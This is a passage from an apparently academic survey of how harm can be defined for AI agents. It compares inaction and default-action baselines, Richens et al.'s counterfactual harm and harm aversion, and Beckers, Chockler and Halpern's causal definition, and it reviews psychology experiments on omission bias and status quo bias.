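Researchers still use the stepwise comparison, often with changes that address one of these weaknesses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a gridworld based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent's task reward was only for reaching a goal quickly, so the researchers added a penalty for any action that lowered its ability to pursue random goals, compared with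 doing nothing at that step.

In one world, a vat with a person inside stood on the shortest path. Without the penalty, the agent smashed the vat to get past, freeing the person in 98.7 percent of the final training episodes. With the penalty, it rescued the person in only 0.3 percent. The penalty applied to smashing the vat but not to leaving the person inside, because they would have stayed trapped if the agent had done nothing. Tong and colleagues then added a term that made the same comparison from the trapped person's position and counted improvements as well as losses, and the rescue rate rose to 99.8 percent. The stepwise baseline stayed the same, and the agent became helpful only when it received credit for making someone better off.

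Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to medical treatment. At each step, a patient suffers harm if the chosen treatment gives a worse outcome than a reference treatment would have. In their example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two steps, and medication is the reference. Surgery at both steps gives the best total outcome, 30, but half of the treatments leave a patient worse off than medication would have. Switching everyone to medication at the second step lowers the total to 29 and the share of harmful treatments to a quarter.

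Part of that improvement follows from the definition, because a patient who receives the reference treatment cannot count as harmed. Yet at the second step at least one patient must have done better with surgery, or the total could not have been higher. The harm rate also uses only the outcome at the current step. If surgery at the first step caused a complication at the second, the complication would lower the expected total but not appear in the harm rate, much as a comparison without rollouts misses the falling vase.

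For agents that handle email and payments, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* replaces the no-op with a safe default for each action. Instead of sending an email, the agent saves a draft, and instead of paying an invoice, it drafts the payment for approval. The price of an action is the risk of loss if the agent carries it out minus the risk if it takes the default. In both cases the same fixed policy continues afterwards, which avoids simulating an agent that jumps and then can't land because it has stopped acting. But actions that reduce risk earn no credit, so an agent charged for opening a door would get nothing for closing it.

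*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes impact measures such as attainable utility as limited to fairly simple environments, because the agent must observe the state of the world. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* avoids part of this problem by having several overseers score each action, then comparing those scores with the scores for a cautious default, such as deferring to a person.

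A more basic limitation is that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes. Turner made a similar point in 2020 with the example of a vase on the other side of the planet, which would never affect the agent's calculations. Similarly, if none of the agent's auxiliary goals involves a user's photographs, the agent can delete them all without losing any ability that the penalty measures.

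## Comparing with a default action or a default level of welfare

The baselines in impact measures describe what happens by default, not what should happen. In the 2020 forum exchange, Krakovna, posting as Vika, gave a practical reason: specifying what should happen usually requires people to supply information about each situation, which impact measures generally try to avoid. Turner added, "how do you know what should happen?"

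In 2022, two groups of researchers published definitions of harm that do require people to supply this kind of information. One group compares an outcome with the result of a default action. The other checks whether the outcome falls below a default utility, a level of welfare that someone has to choose. Neither default has to be what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

### The counterfactual comparative account

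Both definitions grew out of the counterfactual comparative account of harm, the view that an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) counts an event as harmful overall for a person if and only if the person is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur than they are as a result of it. The closest world is the one most like ours. The inaction baseline is a special case in which the agent does nothing in that other world.

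The account has two well-known problems. One is preemption, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. In an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The account therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

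The other problem is with cases where someone fails to benefit another person. Robin would have been better off if Batman had given him the golf clubs, so the account seems to imply that Batman harmed him by keeping them. Most people would say Batman only failed to do him a favour.

Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) argues that context settles such cases. As Hanna explains it, whether Robin was harmed depends on how close he was to getting the clubs. He suffered a harm if he was about to get them and something intervened to stop it, but he merely missed a benefit if something would have had to intervene for him to get them.

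Hanna accepts a conclusion that others find absurd, that Batman harms Robin by keeping the clubs he was going to give him. In Bradley's version of the story, the Joker talks Batman into keeping them. Hanna thinks the Joker harms Robin, if only slightly, by depriving him of a present. The Joker's talk has this effect only because Batman changes his mind, so if one of them harms Robin, both do. This argument will persuade only people who already agree that the Joker harms Robin. Hanna suspects that the rest hesitate because they are readier to call an act harmful when it is wrong or badly meant.

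Klocksiem's distinction already relies on something like a default, namely what was about to happen. The 2022 definitions make that default an explicit input.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares an action's outcome with the outcome of a default action. Its main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. The survival rate is 80 percent under both treatments, but only treatment 2 kills people who would have lived without it.

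To calculate how many, Richens and colleagues use a structural causal model. This is a set of variables with an equation for each, which gives its value from the values of its causes, plus some background factors that the model doesn't explain. Here the background factors are three facts about each patient that nobody can observe. Half of the patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40 percent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 percent are allergic to treatment 2. These facts are independent of one another. The equations are simple:

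- An untreated patient survives if robust.
- A patient on treatment 1 survives if robust or not resistant.
- A patient on treatment 2 survives if not allergic.

To find what would have happened to a patient under another treatment, one keeps the patient's background facts fixed, changes the treatment and reapplies the equations.

Let $a$ be the action taken, $\bar{a}$ the default action, $x$ the circumstances, $y$ the outcome and $U$ the utility of the person affected. The harm is

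$$h(a,x,y) = \int_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\, \max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}.$$

Here $y^*$ is an outcome that the default action might have led to. The formula takes how much better that outcome would have been for the person, or zero if it would have been no better, and averages this over the possibilities, given what actually happened.

Let survival be worth 1, death 0, and the default action be no treatment. Someone who dies after treatment 2 must have been allergic, but had a 50% chance of being robust and surviving without treatment, so the harm is 0.5. One patient in five dies this way, so the expected harm before treatment is 0.1. Someone who dies after treatment 1 cannot have been robust and would also have died without treatment, so the harm is 0. The benefit $b$ uses the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

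| Action | Survival | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the difference in expected utility from the default:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a,x] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \bar a,x] = \mathbb{E}[b \mid a,x] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid a,x].$$

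For both treatments that difference is 0.3, so an agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between them. To change this, Richens and colleagues subtract the harm a second time, with a weight $\lambda_h$ that they call harm aversion:

$$V(a,x,y) = U(a,x,y) - \lambda_h\, h(a,x,y).$$

$V$ is the harm-penalized utility. When $\lambda_h = 1$, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. The formula has the same form as an impact penalty that counts only decreases, but it counts decreases in the person's welfare.

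### Harm aversion and loss aversion

Harm aversion turns out to be a form of loss aversion. Taking the expected value of $V$ and substituting the equation for benefit and harm gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid a,x] = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \bar a,x] + \mathbb{E}[b \mid a,x] - (1+\lambda_h)\,\mathbb{E}[h \mid a,x].$$

The first term is the same whichever action the agent takes, so the agent ranks actions by gains minus losses, with each loss weighing $1+\lambda_h$ times as much as an equal gain. This is prospect theory's value function with straight lines instead of curves and the outcome of the default action as the reference point. As with a penalty on decreases in euros, setting $\lambda_h = 1.25$ makes losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, which matches the median loss aversion of Tversky and Kahneman's students.

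The comparison has to be made patient by patient, though. The economist Robert Sugden proposed a model of choice with this structure in 2003. The reference point is an uncertain prospect, and a person compares each result with what that prospect would have given in the same state of the world.

Kőszegi and Rabin's model instead draws the outcome and the reference point independently. Suppose the reference point is the untreated patient's even chance of survival. A loss occurs when the patient dies under treatment but survives in the reference draw, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for both treatments. The expected gain is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for both. The model therefore scores the two treatments equally, however heavily it weights losses.

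That may be right as a description of feelings. The family of a patient who died doesn't know whether the patient was robust and, if told only the survival rates, would have the same reason for disappointment under either treatment. Sugden's comparison is better suited to a question about responsibility, because one patient in ten dies because of treatment 2, even if nobody can tell which one.

### An investment and a drug dose

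Richens and colleagues also imagine an AI assistant managing an investment for Alice. She has put in 80 dollars and expects a return of 100, with a standard deviation of 100. The assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that adds 10 dollars for certain, or cancel the investment and return her 80 dollars. The default action is to leave the investment alone.

An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost 100 dollars, she now loses 2,000. An assistant that also subtracts a penalty for variance, as is standard in finance, never makes the clever trade, although that trade leaves Alice better off whatever the market does. Richens and colleagues write that this assistant may reduce the investment, but by their formulas it either cancels the investment or multiplies it by at least 1.6. The penalty applies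 to the market's swings as if the assistant had caused them, and cancelling the investment removes them all from Alice's return. Compared with the default, cancelling has an expected harm of about 51 dollars, because the investment would often have returned more than 80 dollars.

A harm-averse assistant never cancels, but it makes the clever trade only if its harm aversion is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, because the expected return is 2,000 dollars and the expected harm is only about 158. An assistant with the students' loss aversion, a $\lambda_h$ of 1.25, would therefore take this gamble, with a 16 percent chance of leaving Alice worse off than the default. Penalizing harm doesn't make the agent cautious with other people's money, though it does keep the agent from confusing its own effects with the market's.

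Their other application uses trial data on the drug aripiprazole. A statistical model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose, and the default is a dose of zero. Average improvement is greatest at 19.3 milligrams. A lower dose reduces the expected harm by 90 percent and the effect of the treatment by only 2 percent.

However, the harm was tiny to begin with. With the parameters that Richens and colleagues report, the best dose improves symptoms by about 10.4 points on a standard scale, and its expected harm is roughly 0.005 points. The lower dose gives up about 0.2 points of improvement to avoid less than 0.005 points of harm, which is worthwhile only for someone who gives harm more than forty times the weight of a benefit. Richens and colleagues consider large weights appropriate in medicine, and with a harm aversion of 100 the best dose falls to 17.3 milligrams.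 The expected harm is so low partly because the model assumes that the unexplained variation in a patient's symptoms would have been the same at either dose.

### What outcome data cannot reveal

Richens and colleagues' main theorem concerns what they call factual objectives, which score an action by the circumstances, the action itself and the outcome, without considering what would have happened otherwise. Nearly all reward functions are of this kind. An action is strictly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm, so avoiding such actions is a minimal standard of safety. For any factual objective, the way actions lead to outcomes can change so that maximizing the objective allows a strictly harmful action, even if the agent retrains in the new conditions.

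The proof constructs two worlds in which each action leads to each outcome with the same frequency. In one world, the deaths under a certain action fall mainly on people who would have survived under the default action. In the other, they fall mainly on people who would have died anyway. A factual objective gives that action the same score in both worlds, although the action is more harmful than an alternative in the first and less harmful in the second. The objective therefore allows the wrong choice in at least one of the worlds.

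The theorem assumes that outcomes matter to the user. There must be a situation with at least three actions, including the default, in which the best result of each action is better than the worst result of another. This assumption is weak, but the theorem shows only that a harmful change exists, not that one is likely. An agent that maximizes the user's expected utility can go wrong in this sense only when two actions tie in expected utility, as the two treatments do.

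Richens and colleagues prove that maximizing harm-penalized utility never leads to a strictly harmful action, but the result holds only if the agent knows the causal model. The two worlds in the proof produce identical outcome data, so an agent that had learned only from such data could not tell which world it was in, whatever its objective.

The treatments have the same problem. A trial would find 50 percent survival without treatment and 80 percent with either drug. Those figures alone are compatible with an expected harm anywhere between 0 and 0.2 for each drug. Only knowledge of how the drugs work, such as knowing that treatment 1 never kills anyone, can narrow that range. When the model is unknown, Richens and colleagues propose calculating an upper bound on the harm.

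Li and colleagues met this obstacle in estimating their harm rate. It depends on the correlation $\rho$ between a patient's outcomes under the chosen treatment and the reference treatment, and nobody ever observes both. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, the probability of harm is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,a') - r(x,a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{a'}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right),$$

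where $r$ is the average outcome, $\sigma$ its standard deviation, $a'$ the reference action and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the new treatment is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1. The formula then gives a 24 percent chance of harm if the correlation is 0, but only about 1 percent if it is 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible correlations to see whether the conclusions hold.

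### Choosing the default action

Richens and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default action. They argue that ordinary questions about harm usually imply a default action, and illustrate this with variations on the two treatments. The figures below are the harm to a patient who has died.

| What happened | Implied default | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor gave treatment 1 | No treatment | 0 |
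| A doctor gave nothing, though guidelines required treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | 0.6 |
| A passer-by with no duty of care gave nothing | No treatment | 0 |
| A doctor followed guidelines and gave treatment 2, which caused an allergic reaction | No treatment | 0.5 |

The negligent doctor and the passer-by did the same thing with the same result. The verdicts differ only because the doctor had a duty to treat the patient. A default action can therefore include a judgment about what should happen, which Krakovna wanted to keep out of a baseline.

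Whether failing to benefit someone counts as harm also depends on the default action. If Alice decides not to give her golf clubs to Bob, she does no harm, because the default is that she keeps them. But if she is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid for the clubs, withholding them harms him, because the default is that she hands them over.

Comparing with a default action can miss harm in cases of preemption, where one act happens just before another that would have had the same effect. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob is no worse off than if Alice had left him alone. Richens and colleagues therefore measure harm along selected causal paths. They hold Eve's behaviour as it actually was, so she steals nothing, and ask what would have happened if Alice had stolen nothing too. Bob would still have his clubs, so Alice's theft did direct harm.

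Anyone asking whether an action caused harm has to decide which causal paths to include. Richens and colleagues show why with two stories. In one, Alice steals 1 dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing 2 dollars from him. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice shoots Bob so that he dies without pain. The two stories have the same causal model, yet most people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because Alice fired to prevent what Eve would have done. This reading is sensible, but it relies on Alice's motive, which the formula doesn't include.

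### A default utility and a cause

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare the outcome with a default utility $d$ and ask separately what caused the outcome. Suppose an event $X = x$ was followed by an outcome $o$ with utility $u(o)$. The event harmed the person if there is an alternative $x'$ for which two conditions hold:

- **H1:** $u(o) < d$. The outcome is worse than the default utility.
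- **H2:** $X = x$ rather than $X = x'$ caused $o$ rather than some outcome $o'$, and $u(o) < u(o')$. The event caused this outcome instead of a better one.

It strictly harmed the person if a third condition also holds:

- **H3:** $u(o) \le u(o'')$, where $o''$ is what would really have followed from $x'$. The alternative would not have turned out worse.

In H2, "caused" has a technical meaning that Beckers and colleagues take from Halpern's earlier research on causation. To test whether an event was a cause, one changes it to the alternative and checks whether the outcome changes, as in the counterfactual comparative account, but one may also hold other variables at their actual values.

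This solves preemption. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and it harmed him because the natural default is the utility of being alive. H3 also holds, because he would have been no worse off if the cannonball had killed him.

H1 handles cases of failing to benefit someone. Nothing in the story entitles Robin to expect golf clubs, so the default is the utility of having none. Robin isn't below that default, so Batman hasn't harmed him. Beckers and colleagues then suppose that Batman is a professional golfer who has bought clubs every season for Robin, his long-serving caddy. The default now plausibly includes the clubs, and keeping them is a harm. They make the same point about tipping. In the United States, where waiters depend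 on tips, the default is to receive one, so a customer who decides not to tip harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the same decision harms no one.

H2 is needed because the default may be impossible to reach. For example, after a successful operation that can give only temporary relief, the patient is still worse off than someone alive and healthy, but the surgeon did no harm because no available alternative would have been better.

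In Beckers and colleagues' main example, a self-driving car with its driver, Bob, inside finds a stationary car ahead on a highway. It would hit that car in 8 seconds, but Bob is allowed 10 seconds to take over. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob. Let his utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car, and let the default be 1.

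H1 holds because 0.5 is below 1. For H2, we may hold fixed the fact that Bob never hit the other car. With that fixed, he would have been unhurt if his car had not steered into the fence, so steering caused his injury and harmed him. H3 fails because without steering he would in fact have hit the other car and ended up at 0, which is worse than 0.5. The manufacturer can therefore say that the car did harm but no strict harm.

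Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved around the obstacle. If the model includes alerting him as a third option, and if he is right about his driving, all three conditions hold and the car strictly harmed him. On Richens and colleagues' definition, the dispute would be about which action is the default, because steering benefited Bob by 0.5 compared with staying on course but harmed him by 0.5 compared with alerting him.

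### What each side says against the other

Beckers and colleagues object that, under Richens and colleagues' definition, an agent that takes the default action can never do harm. If a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, terrible reaction, the doctor has plainly harmed the patient. But following the guidelines is the obvious default action, so the definition finds no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that an action is harmless only in comparison with itself, and that asking whether this drug did harm implies a comparison with no treatment. This answer works only if the person asking knows to change the default.

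The other complaint is that Richens and colleagues offer no principle for choosing causal paths. Beckers and colleagues accept that choosing the right paths gives the right verdicts, but say that without a principle it is easy to choose paths that produce a desired verdict.

Richens and colleagues think that their critics' test for causation finds harm where there is none. In one example, a soldier is drowning and an officer on the bank has a duty to help. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier, who would have died either way. But the test allows us to hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter never fired. A rescue would then have succeeded, so under the test the officer's decision caused the death and counts as a harm.

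Leaving the cannonball, the backup cause, out of the comparison gave the right verdict on the heart attack. Leaving out the first sharpshooter is the same step, so anyone who wants to blame the heart attack but not the officer needs some further difference between them. One possible difference is that the officer only failed to act.

Richens and colleagues' objection to H1 is more troubling for an AI agent. Bob has 1 dollar, Alice steals some money from him, and Eve replaces it. If the default is the dollar he started with, he isn't below it, so under H1 the theft harmed nobody. The same problem can arise for the user whose portfolio ended at 900 euros after a last trade that cost 30. If the default utility is that of the 950 euros the company promised, H1 to H3 all hold and the trade was a harm. If the company had promised only 880, H1 would fail and the same trade would have harmed nobody.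 Comparing with a default action of skipping the trade gives a harm of 30 euros in both cases.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure the amount of harm. In a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues compare an outcome with the best alternative, capping that alternative's utility at the default. Richens and colleagues object that this makes treatment 1 harmful, since some people who die after it would have survived on treatment 2. A simple average over patients in their model gives 0.16 for each treatment, so this measure also fails to distinguish the treatments unless the modeller leaves one of them out of the alternatives. Beckers and colleagues argue, however, that a simple average isn't always appropriate.

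Finally, as a model grows, it quickly becomes impossible to check every alternative and every set of facts that could be held fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect models of harm to have only a few variables. Richens and colleagues reply that even their simple drug model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes.

### Whoever picks the default picks the verdict

Under both definitions, withholding a tip can be a harm in one country and not in another. An obvious objection is that the definition then seems to contribute little, because whoever chose the default has already decided the case. Neither group denies this. Beckers and colleagues call the flexibility a feature and don't say how to choose a default. In their view, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by euthanasia may simply have different defaults. Richens and colleagues compare choosing a default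 to choosing a control group in a trial, which the definition of a treatment effect also leaves open.

When the default is explicit, people can at least see what they are arguing about. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital whose software finds tumours better than doctors do on average, but misses one that a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with a human diagnosis, while the hospital says the comparison should include only outcomes possible under its policy of using the software. The two sides can agree on every medical fact and still disagree about which default to use.

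But the parties don't have equal influence over the model. The manufacturer of the self-driving car programmed it with only two options, steering into the fence or not intervening, and a model with only those options can't represent Bob's complaint. The list of alternatives can therefore matter as much as the default. Beckers and colleagues show this with a woman who breaks another woman's arm while pulling her out of a river. The rescuer did no harm if the model's only alternative is leaving her to drown, but if the model also includes a rescue without a broken arm, the verdict depends on the default utility.

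*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) suggests defining harm relative to a default utility when writing safety specifications, the formal descriptions of what an AI system must not do. It describes the default as the expected or "normal" utility in the situation and takes it as given. Setting the default in a specification before deployment prevents anyone from adjusting it after an accident, but a developer who sets it low will have a system that rarely counts as harmful.

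### Changing the default with each comparison

*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) raises a different difficulty, which appears when there are more than two options. It uses three hypothetical options for a patient with latent tuberculosis and ranks six outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

| Option | Possible outcomes (rank) |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 keep latent tuberculosis (4) |
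| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multiple-drug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover fully (6) |

Sawant and Stensrud define the harm of a new treatment as the probability that a patient does worse on it than on the current standard. Under their rule, a hospital switches to the new treatment if it is at least as likely to help as to harm. Strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, depending on how the outcomes are correlated, and weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3. A hospital that followed the rule would therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients do better untreated than on weak antibiotics.

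The cycle arises because the rule doesn't account for the size of each harm and the default changes with each comparison. Richens and colleagues' harm-penalized utility avoids the cycle because a harm-averse agent leaves the current default only if expected utility rises by more than the harm penalty. Expected utility therefore increases with every switch, so no series of switches can lead back to the start. If utility equals rank, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5, so the agent would stay with whichever one was already the default. This bias towards the status quo is what one would expect from an agent that is loss averse around its default.

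Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing only expected utilities, which always gives a consistent ranking and requires no guesses about individual patients. But by this measure the two treatments that each save 80 percent are equally good, and the main disagreement is over whether that is a defect. Nobody can know in advance whom treatment 2 will kill, and every patient has the same 80 percent chance of survival under either treatment, so a patient choosing for themselves has little reason to care which one they get. Richens and colleagues think doctors do have a reason to care, because the doctor causes some of the deaths under treatment 2, while the disease causes all the deaths under treatment 1.

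### Averages and individual cases

Marklund and colleagues also compare averages in their definition of catastrophic performance, since their no-agent baseline is an expected value. An agent that gave everyone treatment 2 would raise survival from 0.5 to 0.8 and so would not count as detrimental, even though, out of every ten patients, it would kill one who would otherwise have lived. Averaging hardly matters for catastrophes that affect nearly everyone, but it does matter for a single user asking about their own case.

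Marklund and colleagues mention a related 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, in which the reference is an agent that always hands the decision to a human. This is a default policy in Richens and colleagues' sense, and it suits the case of the agent that takes over a moving car, because a human would keep steering.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies a similar default to individual cases. The system helps an expert by narrowing down the possible answers, and the default is the expert deciding alone. Harm can occur only where the expert would have been right without help. Suppose experts get 80 cases in 100 right alone and 90 with the system, but 5 of the original 80 are now wrong. Experts get 10 more cases right overall, but the harm is still 5 in 100. The user sets a limit on expected harm, and the method looks for system settings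 that stay below it.

The agent's own expectations may differ from all of this. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an AI's expected harm as how much more utility the AI thinks a default decision would have produced, based on its internal model of the world. The paper proves that an observer can bound this quantity by watching what the AI does, though the observer still has to specify the default decision.

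## How people judge harm by acting and harm by failing to act

Under the inaction baseline, an agent that does nothing can never do harm. People partly judge one another in the same way. They tend to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by not acting, which psychologists call omission bias. The classic experiments on omission bias, from the early 1990s, test the inaction baseline only indirectly, because they involve human actors and the researchers asked about immorality, good decisions and feelings rather than about who had harmed whom.

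### A salad dressing and a runaway train

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) told 57 students about John, a club tennis player who is about to face the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Lendl orders it himself and John says nothing. In both endings, Lendl gets a stomach ache, as John hoped.

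John's silence makes no difference when the baseline is inaction, and 37 of the 57 students rated it less immoral than recommending the dressing. Only one student rated an omission as worse. In a similar story, a witness either lies to the police about a car accident or says nothing while they blame the wrong driver, and 39 students rated her silence less immoral than the lie. Students who rated the act and the omission differently put them about 28 points apart on average, on a 100-point scale.

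Some of this difference could arise because people guess that a person who speaks up wants the harm more. Spranca and colleagues therefore tried a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it. Of the 33 people who agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings, 10 still judged the recommendation worse, none judged the silence worse, and 23 made no distinction. So most of these people did not excuse John on the grounds that Lendl would have eaten the dressing anyway.

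A stricter test uses a story about a train. Sam, a mechanic, sees a train rolling towards men who can't hear it. He can switch the train to another track, where other men are working.

| What Sam does | Men at risk | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the train from three men to two | 2 | one fewer |
| Leaves it heading for two men | 2 | no difference |
| Leaves it heading for three men | 3 | no difference |
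| Switches the train from two men to three | 3 | one more |

Someone who judged Sam only by the inaction baseline would rank the endings in this order, with the middle two tied. None of the 32 people who gave usable answers ranked them this way. Nine came close, but they thought it was worse to leave the train heading for three men, when Sam could have reduced the number, than to leave it heading for two. Another nine ranked both switches below doing nothing with the same number of men at risk, so they thought less of Sam for switching even when it put fewer men in danger.

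The difference between how people judged acting and failing to act was clearest for the bad outcome. Twenty-one people thought it worse to steer the train towards three men than to let it roll towards three, and nobody thought the opposite. When two men were at risk, 10 people preferred switching and 9 preferred doing nothing.

### How much risk from a vaccine

People sometimes prefer not to act even when acting would do less harm. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. They asked how many vaccine deaths people would accept before refusing to vaccinate their own child.

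Any figure below 10 means fewer deaths, but most people answered well below 9. Among those who were reluctant, the average answer was about 5, and some would accept no risk at all. People were even more reluctant when told that the vaccine deaths would fall on a "risk group", although the overall risk was the same and no test was available to show who belonged to the group.

A parent who would accept at most 5 vaccine deaths per 10,000 children appears to be loss averse, with not vaccinating as the reference point. At that limit, the vaccine saves about 10 children who would have died of flu and kills about 5 who would have lived, so the parent gives each loss twice the weight of a gain. This is close to the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman found among students, and it is a harm aversion of 1 in the formula of Richens and colleagues. But the formula cannot describe parents who accept no risk.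 Baron and Ritov (1994) point out in *Reference points and omission bias* that those parents would have to give no weight to the lives saved.

In another version, people were much less reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. Such a vaccine resembles Richens and colleagues' treatment 1, because it leaves no child worse off than without it. So people seem to care about who dies as well as how many.

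Baron and Ritov repeated the basic vaccination question with 41 people in 1994, using a disease that killed 10 in 10,000. About 20 percent said they probably wouldn't vaccinate if the vaccine killed 1 in 10,000, 34 percent if it killed 5, and 51 percent if it killed 9. Most people would therefore have accepted a vaccine half as deadly as the disease.

In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues studied real decisions about whooping cough vaccination by sending 200 surveys to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against it. Parents who showed omission bias were more likely to resist the vaccine. This is a useful check on the laboratory results, but the magazine's subscribers may not be typical parents. Connolly and Reb, among others, have objected that vaccination is a poor test of omission bias in general, because people may have fixed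 beliefs about matters of life and death and may struggle with small probabilities.

### When keeping things the same takes effort

Suppose a user's insurance policy will lapse unless somebody renews it. The lapse is a loss relative to the starting state, but if the reference point is inaction, the lapse is the default and renewing the policy is the change. Most experiments on status quo bias could not distinguish these reference points, because doing nothing also kept things the same.

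In 1992, Ritov and Baron separated the preference for inaction from the preference for the status quo by describing situations in which things would change unless somebody acted. People tended to let the change happen. They showed no preference for the status quo when both options required action, but still preferred inaction when both options led to something new. They also reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that came from acting, whether or not the action had preserved the status quo.

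Schweitzer's experiments, published in 1994, only partly matched Ritov and Baron's results. Participants again preferred omissions when neither option kept the status quo. But they also preferred the status quo when neither option was an omission, which Ritov and Baron had not found. Baron and Ritov took this to mean that what researchers usually measure as status quo bias combines a preference for doing nothing with, in some cases, a preference for keeping things as they are.

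Their own 1994 cholesterol experiment supported the first of these. They asked 89 people to rate decisions about medication for high cholesterol. In one version, the patient had to choose between staying with the current drug and switching. In the other, the pharmacy would keep supplying the current drug unless the patient asked for a change. In the pharmacy version, 44 percent of people rated doing nothing higher overall, and 22 percent rated acting higher. When staying with the drug required a choice, 30 percent rated staying higher and 25 percent rated switching higher, which was not a significant difference. The results did not depend on whether people imagined themselves as the patient or the doctor.

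But another experiment, with 63 people, found some preference for the starting state. Participants rated decisions about pension funds and trade policy about 7 to 8 points higher, on a scale from −100 to 100, if the interest or unemployment rate would stay exactly where it was, whether or not keeping it there required action.

*Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's 1988 scenarios with more than 600 people and found the bias in three. However, Baron and Ritov had counted the 1988 study among those in which keeping the status quo required no action, so a successful replication doesn't show whether people preferred the status quo or preferred not to act.

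On balance, people care more about whether somebody acted than about whether things stayed the same. That favours the inaction baseline over the starting state. But most of these experiments asked people to choose or rate options, so the results may not apply to a user whose insurance has lapsed and who is judging somebody else's omission.

### Is doing nothing the reference point?

In Baron and Ritov's explanation of omission bias, people judge an act using the result of doing nothing as the reference point. An act that makes things worse then counts as a loss, while an omission that leaves things equally bad counts only as a missed gain. Because of loss aversion, people give the loss more weight.

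In one of their examples, two investors each made a profit of 6,000 shekels but would have made 10,000 if they had decided differently. One had switched shares and the other had kept theirs. By this account, the investor who switched lost 4,000, while the one who stayed missed a gain of 4,000. If losses count 2.25 times as heavily as missed gains, the loss weighs as much as a missed gain of 9,000. Of 62 students at Ben-Gurion University, 68 percent thought the investor who stayed would feel better, and 31 percent chose the one who switched.

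Baron and Ritov also described the same choices with losses instead of profits, and again 68 percent chose the investor who had stayed. This counts against the rival explanation that people compare both investors with the starting state and pay more attention to acts. If they did, acting should have looked especially bad when both investors lost money.

Only the vaccine experiment seemed to support the rival explanation, since people were less willing to vaccinate if few children had died the year before. Baron and Ritov asked another 29 people about this. Of the 16 who showed this pattern, six said they had used last year's deaths to predict this year's, although the instructions already gave that prediction. None of the 16 gave a reason that fitted the rival explanation.

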